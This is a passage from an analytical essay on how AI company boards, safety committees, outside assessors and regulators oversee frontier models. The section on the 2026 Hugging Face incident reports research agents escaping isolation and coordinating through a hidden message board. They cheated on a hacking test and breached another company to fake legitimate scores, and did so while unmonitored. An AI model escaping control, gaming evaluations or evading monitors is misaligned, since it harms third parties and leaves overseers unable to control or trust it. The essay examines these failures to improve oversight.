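The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary, but not the report itself. The lawyers had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. The old board had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

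This appears to contradict Gioino's statement that the directors acted "reportedly in part over safety concerns", but both could be true. A director who thinks the chief executive misreported which safety reviews took place may have no complaint about any particular product and still be unable to oversee safety. The summary also came from a board that took over because the old one was defeated, which is a reason to want the full report.

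Sutskever gave more detail in a sworn deposition for Musk's suit in October 2025. He had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year. In a 52-page memo that the outside directors had requested, he accused Altman of a pattern of lying. Much of the evidence was screenshots that Murati had given him, and he had not checked some of the claims with the people involved. He kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way about the dismissal. He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

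### Too little power, or power badly used

On one reading, the directors lost because they lacked real power. They could dismiss the chief executive, but the employees could leave for Microsoft, which supplied the company's computers and was ready to hire them. Toner and McCauley similarly argued in the Economist in May 2024 that companies can't reliably govern themselves under pressure to make a profit.

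The other reading is that the directors had enough power and used it badly. They gave no reasons that employees could weigh, their interim chief executive did not support Altman's dismissal, and they surprised the company's most important partner. Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor, went further, telling Gioino that the directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission", because Altman is still there, while the directors who cared about safety and several leading researchers who shared their concerns have left.

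Fried describes the outcome fairly, but he may attribute too much of it to the dismissal. Researchers had been leaving OpenAI over safety for years, and several of them founded Anthropic in 2021. Nobody knows what the old board would have achieved if it had stayed quiet and kept its seats.

The criticism of the process is hard to rebut. A board with a verified list of incidents, a willing successor and a prepared explanation would have had a better chance. It might still have lost, because even a good explanation would have left the share sale in doubt and Nadella with the same reason to make his offer.

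The episode is weaker evidence about a board's power to refuse to approve a model, because employees then face a delay rather than the loss of a leader they may like and, in this case, of a large payment. The SSC's chair testified that nobody pushed back when the committee later asked for two delays. In 2023 the directors had no well-established step between asking Altman questions and dismissing him. Their successors have one in the explicit power to halt a release, which the state attorneys general secured in 2025.

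A board's power to dismiss the chief executive is weaker when the staff support him. A chief executive who returned within five days because the staff backed him can expect the same support in a dispute over a model they have spent a year building. The directors know this, so they may ask for less than they think is needed.

Some of the signs were visible before the vote. One partner supplied nearly all of OpenAI's computing power, and the employees' wealth depended on a share sale that was weeks away. A board can test whether it could hold to a refusal by rehearsing one in advance. It would decide who would run the company if the chief executive resigned in protest, who would call the largest investor, and what to tell the staff in the first hour. If the board can't answer these questions, it is likely to back down.

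### Harm in a test that no board had reviewed

OpenAI's board had gained a safety committee and the power to halt releases by the time the company's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Neither helped much, because most of the damage came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the break-in developed. In May and June the company was training several research models through trial and reward. It ran them as agents, which are copies of a model that work through tasks on their own. It intended to keep many of these agents isolated from one another and from the internet. The agents found a way to leave each other messages on a shared internal service, and then to reach the internet through that service.

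In July OpenAI gave such agents a test of hacking skill that included 198 tasks none of its models had ever solved. Agents stuck on those tasks pooled their work and began looking for help in other companies' systems. About 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Most of those agents had already obtained answers by cheating. They attacked mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked, so that they could make the answers look legitimate.

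OpenAI's staff had several warnings. The table combines OpenAI's account with details from Forlini and Not For Private Gain.

| 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
| 27 June | Responders linked suspicious activity to the test | They advised that stopping it "was not required" |
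| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded the internal service and crashed it | Security staff closed a known gap and rebuilt the service; testing resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken in | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own network | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and found the next day that its models were responsible |

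The first warning came about six weeks before the main break-in, which ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI took another week to realise that its own models were responsible. There may have been another warning. In a letter to Altman, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited outside researchers who found nearly 20,000 posts by agents on an abandoned German website. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about the site by June and taken steps to cut off access.

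The people who let the test continue on 27 June had presumably seen a good deal of odd behaviour that came to nothing, and a test of hacking skill is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking. The facts that would have alarmed them were also spread across the company. One team knew that agents were communicating, while the people dealing with the crash saw a broken service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company at first understood the incident primarily as a security issue.

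How staff classify an incident can decide whether directors hear about it. Staff could accurately have described the events of early July as an outage, which belongs in a reliability report if it belongs in any. They could also have described them as the company's models repeatedly getting out of the places where it had put them, which the SSC should hear about.

OpenAI also had automated monitors covering many training runs and most internal coding, but it had not applied them to these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. That was a legitimate reason to let the models attempt dangerous tasks, but it hardly justified leaving them unmonitored.

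A director who knew nothing about hacking could have discovered the gap by asking which uses of the company's strongest models nobody monitored. That question has a short factual answer, and in June the answer would have included the tests in which the models were most dangerous.

### What the safety committee knew

On 21 July, the day it admitted responsibility for the incident, OpenAI announced that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee" (OpenAI, 2026).

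The committee's earlier role is unknown. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the previous escapes. Blumenthal asked Altman when the committee heard of the breaches, what part it played in the investigation, and whether the company or the board had ever rejected its recommendations. He requested answers by 24 September, but none has been made public.

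If the committee first heard on 20 or 21 July, the company's reporting system failed, because the warnings did not get past the people running and securing the tests. If it heard in June and let the tests continue, the reporting system worked, but the directors misjudged the danger. A new reporting rule would help in the first case, but the second would call for committee members or staff who can recognise a serious warning.

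California's attorney general has since sued both the company and the OpenAI Foundation. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that it failed to follow its internal policies. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

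Anthropic and Meta models also gained access to other organisations' systems after an outside contractor set up the tests incorrectly. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case the most serious, partly because so many agents coordinated and the behaviour had got into the training.

### Making warnings travel upward

OpenAI has promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. It has extended monitoring to all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. These changes address what went wrong in June, but the published description gives no role to the SSC.

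Casar, a member of Congress who wrote to the company twice, pointed out that evaluations continued after the alerts of both 27 June and 5 July. That suggests a narrower rule about restarts. After certain events, which could include a model's unauthorised access to the internet, staff should have to stop the test, tell the chair of the committee within a day, and get consent from somebody outside the testing team before resuming. The directors would not have to meet or understand the technical fault.

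But with more than 80 losses of control, the chair might receive so many reports that they became routine. The company would have to grade them by severity, and whoever did the grading could make the same mistake that staff made in June. The company could partly address this by sending the committee every repeat of a problem that staff had reported as fixed, however minor it looks. For example, the agents were back on the internet by 8 July, within days of the security team's repair.

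Outside assessors may also notice what staff miss. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to internal models and records, and that METR will examine the monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. This puts them close to the stage where the July damage began. Whether it helps the directors depends on who receives the findings, and the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers. The SSC could ask all four firms to report serious findings to it directly.

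### Changing the rule before it applies

Directors can receive every warning and still find that the commitment they meant to enforce has changed, even if no one has deceived them. As a model approaches a threshold, staff learn more about what the company would have to give up to keep the commitment and whether the commitment made sense. Both give them reasons to rewrite it, and even they can find it hard to tell which reason is motivating them.

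Anthropic's policy rewrite of February 2026 is the clearest case. Besides dropping its pause commitment, the company removed a threshold just as it was finding it hard to rule out that the threshold had been crossed. Williams and Freund describe a less obvious change. The old policy started from strict safeguards, which Anthropic could relax if competitors did not match them. The new one starts from a lower level, and Anthropic adopts stronger safeguards only if others do or if it has a clear lead. The same facts about competitors now lead to less protection unless somebody acts to increase it.

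For example, the old policy would eventually have required Anthropic to protect its model weights against theft by governments, while the new one lists that protection among its recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic had serious reasons for the rewrite. Holden Karnofsky, who led it, described how much effort the existing protections had taken and argued that no one can currently achieve the highest level of security. The company did not lower any safeguard already in place. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they largely accept its justification, but they criticize it for letting people believe the old commitment was binding.

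Anthropic made an earlier, seemingly smaller change closer to a release. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to prevent theft by employees with access to systems that handle the model weights. Opus 4 was the first model to which it applied the standard. The rest of the standard remained, and the exemption may have been sensible. But a promise to meet a standard is less informative if the company can change the standard shortly before a release.

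OpenAI published a second safety document, the Frontier Governance Framework, ten weeks before announcing that Astra might have reached the Critical level. The new framework, which California can enforce, lacks the older one's instruction to halt at that level, the commitment most relevant to Astra. OpenAI wrote the new framework to meet legal duties, and nothing shows that it had Astra in mind.

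Timing is the main sign of this failure. When management proposes a change, a director can ask which existing or expected models the new wording would affect. If it would affect none, management loses nothing by delaying the change. If it would affect one model due next month, the directors are in effect voting on that model and should see its test results first.

A board could also apply looser rules only to models whose training begins after the vote, so that the model that prompted the change would still have to meet the old standard. This would cause problems when the old rule is wrong, for instance if it requires a safeguard that no longer works. The board would therefore need a way to grant exceptions, and management would ask for one each time. But management would have to ask openly, for a named model, which is harder than proposing a general improvement to the policy.

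### Drift

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called a company's gradual return to ordinary profit-seeking "amoral drift" and showed how it can happen even when most shareholders would rather it didn't.

Suppose a careful company's shares are worth $100, and a bidder who plans to run it carelessly offers $110. A shareholder who dislikes the harm this would do might give up $30 a share to prevent it. But if there is only a one in a million chance that her own sale decides the outcome, refusing to sell costs her $10 a share for certain, and the expected harm it prevents is worth only $0.00003 a share to her. She sells, as does everyone else who reasons this way, so the bidder wins even though each of them would have paid to prevent it.

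A takeover of this kind can't easily happen at Anthropic, where the founders and the trust elect the directors, or at OpenAI, where the Foundation appoints them, but the same logic can work without shares. In November 2023 each OpenAI employee could reason that their colleagues would leave whether or not they signed the letter, and that it was better to join them at Microsoft than to stay behind alone. Some signed because they admired Altman or thought the board was wrong, so drift explains only part of what happened. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 student note in the Harvard Law Review, applies the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic and expresses doubt that their unusual structures would be enough to prevent drift.

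Drift can also spread between companies. Many developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that others will use its rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding the reports Anthropic offered in exchange. A board that compared its rules with its competitors' would then see nothing unusual, because all of them would have become weaker. Founders may also be losing interest in appointing guardians who can overrule investors. Sutskever and Murati each left OpenAI and started a company, and according to Gioino neither appointed such guardians.

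One proposed remedy is to require a board committee for security and safety by law. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, has a section on making such a committee mandatory at AI start-ups. A legal requirement would stop a company from abolishing its committee when the committee became inconvenient, but it would have less effect on what the committee approves. OpenAI already had such a committee during the weeks when its agents were escaping, and Anthropic's policy already requires its board to approve every change to the rules.

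Directors who approve one small change at a time may never see how much the policy has changed overall, because each proposal compares the new version only with the last. Once a year, someone who did not draft the changes could compare the current policy with the first one and list every case in which the company may now go ahead but would once have had to stop. Anthropic's list would include going ahead with a model that poses unacceptable risks while its competitors carry on, which its 2023 policy allowed only in an "extreme emergency". The directors may have good reasons for every item on the list, but they would have to justify all of them together.

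## What outsiders can check, and the case for authority beyond the board

Anyone can compare two versions of a safety framework, because companies publish them. Finding out whether directors really approved a model is much harder, because any vote took place in private and the company has an incentive to describe it favourably.

### The records a real approval leaves

A real approval should leave a decision dated before the release or training run it allowed, a list of the evidence the directors had by then, and a record of any conditions, objections or delays. Conditions, objections and delays are the most revealing, because a board that approves whatever management proposes can still produce a dated decision and a list of evidence, but it will rarely have challenged a proposal.

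OpenAI and Anthropic publish a good deal of their evidence and very little about what their directors did with it.

| Record | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Dated decision | Dates of threshold findings and releases, but no committee votes | Dates of policy versions, which the board must approve, but no votes on models |
| Evidence | System cards and safety overviews | Risk Reports, with redactions |
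| Conditions | Management's safeguards; none attributed to the SSC | Management's safeguards; none attributed to directors or trustees |
| Dissent | None from directors | Some outside criticism; none from directors |
| Delays | Two formal requests, known from court testimony | None attributed to the board |

A company could publish a one-page notice with the date, the action the board approved, the number of conditions and whether anyone voted against it. The company could fairly object that publishing the full minutes would reveal security details and make directors less candid. But on the day of the vote it could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the minutes, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes a word. An investigator who later obtained the minutes could then confirm that nobody had rewritten them.

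Outsiders can at least check whether a promised document exists. Eleven days after Astra's release, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported a complaint from the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had earlier complained about GPT-5.3-Codex. The group said OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control.

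### OpenAI's missing report

OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware require its public benefit corporation to publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards its mission. The restructuring closed in late October 2025, so the first report was due in autumn 2026. Not For Private Gain found none in early September, and none appears to have come out by early December, so the public still has no annual account of what the SSC has done.

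The report, when it arrives, may not show whether the committee has used its powers. Not For Private Gain summarises the requirement as demonstrating progress towards the mission, and OpenAI could fill many pages with grants and medical research. The group wants OpenAI to disclose when the committee used its powers, how it learned of safety incidents, and how much money and staff it has, in figures comparable from year to year. It also asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, and whether the committee's rights would survive a stock market listing.

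According to *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment published by critics, OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent, because only two of the Foundation's 11 directors do not also sit on the company's board. The critics also describe business ties that came out in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI. About two months after the agreements, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Adam D'Angelo all held shares.

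D'Angelo's stake matters because OpenAI put him on the SSC in 2024. A director with shares in a supplier of computing power may gain when OpenAI trains larger models, which gives him a personal interest in a vote on whether to start a training run. He may well have disclosed the stake to his colleagues and stayed out of the decision on the contract. But outsiders learned of the stake, and of the committee's two requests for delay, through litigation.

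### What the attorneys general can see

The two attorneys general have much better access than the public. OpenAI's leaders must meet with them regularly, and the attorneys general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. They may already know how the SSC handled Astra, but nothing about the meetings is public.

When California accepted OpenAI's restructuring, Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office had secured concessions that ensured "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). A little over a year later, he sued the company. He alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and that it answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders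 (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026).

OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. No court has decided who is right. If Bonta is right, a state's chief law enforcement officer could not get a full list of incidents even with subpoenas and a right to regular meetings, so a journalist or researcher has little hope of getting one.

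The suit may produce better evidence than the meetings have, because the Foundation is a defendant and the state can demand the committee's minutes and question its members under oath. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

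### What Anthropic's listing adds

Since Anthropic's stock market listing, outsiders have known that removing the LTBT takes the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights, according to an NPR story carried in Head Topics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*. That is a higher bar than for directing the Class F share, which four founders can do. Even so, Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that the founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether a model was safe, and "neutralize their control rights".

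As a listed company, Anthropic must generally report a director's departure within four business days, so a vacancy like the one that ended the trust's working majority in 2026 would now become public within a week. Once a year it must also describe how its board oversees risk, say how often the board met, and name any director who attended fewer than three quarters of the meetings.

These rules protect investors, so they reveal less about danger to everyone else. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's filing and 38 in SpaceX's. Anthropic warned, for example, that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Lawyers write such warnings broadly so that investors can't later claim they weren't told. Outsiders can't tell from the 93 pages whether the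 directors examined a particular model.

Liability for false statements may be more useful. If Anthropic told investors that its board reviewed every frontier model before release, and the board had not, investors who lost money when the truth came out could sue. They would not need the $2 million of shares required to challenge how the directors balanced profit against the public benefit. But Anthropic can avoid this risk by saying little about what its board does.

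Stockholders can also ask to inspect a Delaware company's records if they have a proper purpose, and anyone can now become an Anthropic stockholder by buying a share. Since a 2025 change in the law, this right has mainly covered formal records, such as minutes and the papers given to directors. If directors settle their doubts about a model in private phone calls, outsiders may never learn of those doubts.

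### Employees and outside ratings

An employee who prepared the board's papers would know whether the directors got them two weeks or two hours before a release. California's law protects certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities, and also requires an internal channel for such reports. But a disclosure that stopped a major model could cost the person who made it, and all their colleagues, a lot of money. NPR put the combined equity of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, though the distribution is surely very uneven.

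Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that both it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". According to Mint's *Anthropics IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, Dario Amodei responded with his essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown. Coxon's resignation thus had a more visible effect than most governance reports have, although a resignation reveals little about what the directors knew.

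Independent ratings are easier to compare. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies for its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, the panel used public documents and the companies' answers to a survey to grade eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including governance and accountability. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got above a D for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe.

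Those grades predate Anthropic's policy rewrite, the Hugging Face break-in and Astra. The method also favours companies that write good documents. A panel can credit a company for having a safety committee that can halt releases, but it can't see whether the committee read the evidence.

### Assessors inside the company

Amodei proposed in September that independent evaluators work inside Anthropic and other developers. Altman promised that the evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the first four organisations that would take part.

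The arrangement with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, is the best documented. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that six people will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers. They will test four claims that a director would want checked before approving a model: that training did not reward such behaviour, that hard tests do not bring it out, that it has not happened in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

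OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and readers will at least know that information is missing.

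Apollo's people will see less than an employee would. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts them, they must involve the company before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but concluded that it falls short of Altman's promise.

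None of the four published assignments covers how management or the SSC makes decisions. The assessors will study training, testing and monitoring, so they might find that a safeguard was weak without learning whether any director knew. OpenAI could add decision-making to their work. An assessor would need only to confirm when the SSC received the evidence, whether it decided before the release, and whether management met the SSC's conditions.

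According to Mint, an outside evaluation by METR found that Anthropic's development of AI had roughly doubled in speed. This should matter to Anthropic's directors because, under the company's policy, a doubling in the pace of AI progress can make a model "highly capable". The two measures may differ, and the board should ask whether they do.

### Why a better board may still not be enough

Complete records and strict assessors would show whether a board had done its job. But the people a catastrophe would hurt still couldn't elect the directors, or sue them for giving public safety too little weight. OpenAI's Foundation does owe a duty to the public, but in practice the attorneys general have to enforce it.

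A company also can't lose more than it has. Anthropic told investors that damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure against, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. After its first day of trading, the company was worth $1.75 trillion. If one of its models caused $10 trillion of harm and courts took everything the company was worth, other people would still bear more than four fifths of the loss. Directors who considered only their stockholders' losses, however carefully, would therefore ignore most of the potential harm.

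Competition creates a separate problem, which good directors can't solve either. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's filing that the company would slow down only if the whole industry did. He also found that its core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A month later Anthropic unilaterally delayed a training run by six weeks, so his first conclusion was too strong. But a board that wanted a six-month delay would have to explain to investors why the company should risk losing the race it had just described to them.

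OpenAI made a similar complaint in an essay published on 30 November, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. The company wrote that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and that its pause in September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

OpenAI's Charter offers a remedy by promising that if a careful, well-intentioned project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, the company will stop competing with it and start helping it. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has given little indication of how it now regards this promise. To act on it, OpenAI's own directors would have to decide that a rival was both ahead and trustworthy, when they would have the most to lose by admitting it.

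Outside authority could change a board's decision because it can bind every developer at once. A board that favours waiting would no longer have to trust its rivals to wait too. Altman made a version of this case to the UN Security Council when he called for global standards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

### Mandatory tests and shared thresholds

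The companies' own proposals differ on who could overrule a board. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would give that power to the government. He wants qualified outsiders to test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks.

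A government agency could do the testing, or private organisations could under government inspection. Amodei would limit the power to those four dangers and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He at first favoured transparency rules because he thought nobody yet knew enough about the risks to write good binding law. Anthropic was still backing transparency rules in early 2026. He says Mythos helped convince him it was time to go further.

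Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on 22 November that developers should share measures of AI progress and of their ability to monitor models, and use them to decide when to go further. Altman and Brockman built on this in the essay of 30 November, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They want every developer to show that it has sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models. They also want a limit, which could change over time, on how far AI may surpass human abilities.

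OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen and is usually lower for more capable models. A perplexity score would be harder to dispute than a phrase like "many hardened systems", so staff would have less room to decide that a model had stayed just below a threshold. But companies would have to use the same text and keep it out of training. Perplexity also misses much of what a model learns later through trial and reward, the kind of training that produced the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in.

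As reported, the essay gives nobody the power to enforce these thresholds. Until somebody has that power, a company's own board or management would decide whether its safeguards were sufficient, and rivals could only complain. Common thresholds would still help, because outsiders could see which companies had passed one and compare the reasons they gave.

### Three proposals in Congress

Three proposals before the US Congress would give a regulator final authority over dangerous AI models. None is law. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, described them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could have models evaluated, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

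Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government overrule a board by blocking a model, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. The regulator would therefore resemble OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can also halt a release but has no fixed standard for when to do so. If the regulator did nothing, the company's decision would stand.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. The regulator could overrule a board by withholding that approval. Approval before release is the strongest form of approval, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI routinely gives its own directors this power. It is also the form most vulnerable to understaffing at the regulator, since a backlog would delay safe models along with dangerous ones.

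The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies and letting the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The government could then overrule a board about development as well as release. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Companies would then bear more of the public's losses, and directors are already expected under Delaware law to watch for losses to the company. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and a developer that releases a major model every 110 days or so could release about five in that time.

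### The case against a regulator

Opponents of such laws doubt that officials will know enough. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge needed for good decisions is scattered among many people, and that no central authority can collect it. Amodei grants that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated costs and benefits, which often makes regulation "both ineffective and burdensome". He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which people struggle to foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

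Regulators are also slow. Amodei himself complains that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory system, and he expects AI to overwhelm the agencies with new treatments. A critic could reasonably ask why an agency for AI, which changes faster than medicine, would cope any better.

Supporters of authority beyond the board should worry most about the objection that the largest companies may end up controlling the rules. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it to their benefit. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist with investments in AI, applied the idea in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He compared AI's critics to the campaigners for Prohibition, some of whom sincerely feared alcohol, while bootleggers profited from the ban. In his account, AI's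 bootleggers are chief executives who want the government to protect them from start-ups and free, open models.

Anthropic is an obvious target for this charge because it has drafted a legislative proposal on testing, intends to back it with substantial money, and already runs many of the tests it would require. A rule that costs Anthropic a few million dollars might keep a smaller rival out of the market. Amodei's threshold for computing power would exempt most small companies for now, but a start-up that hoped to compete with Anthropic would have to cross it.

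The objections about knowledge also apply to boards. Directors depend on management for their information, and they usually see only one company's models. A regulator that tested every company's models could notice that one developer's safeguards were far weaker than another's, which no board can do. The risk of capture is harder to answer, and it is a reason to keep the regulator's power narrow, require it to publish its reasons, and pay testers from a common fund so that no company chooses its own testers.

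### What a board does when a regulator can say no

Amodei wants AI to have a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can keep unsafe aircraft from flying. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017, after relying on Boeing's own employees for much of the checking. It let the plane keep flying after the first crash, in October 2018, and grounded it three days after the second, in March 2019.

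Boeing later agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the agency. Two of its pilots had misled officials about the flight-control software involved in both crashes. An AI regulator would face the same difficulty if it relied on a developer's account of its tests. A board is well placed to prevent this. It can have internal audit compare what the company sends the government with what the staff found, and insist that dissenting views go to the regulator too.

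After the first crash, Boeing's directors could also have stopped deliveries and urged airlines to ground the planes they already had, before the FAA acted. A board can stop its own company's product because it isn't yet satisfied, while a regulator usually has to justify an order with evidence that will survive a challenge. When an AI developer's own monitors find something alarming, its directors may know more than any official for several days.

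Some decisions would remain entirely with the company. A law that requires approval for release would not necessarily cover a training run or internal use, and a model that passes the legal test may still be more dangerous than the company should accept. Directors who treat the government's approval as a substitute for their own would leave those decisions to management. The government's approval would not necessarily protect them legally either, since Blue Bell's directors could not rely on the company's nominal compliance with federal food rules.
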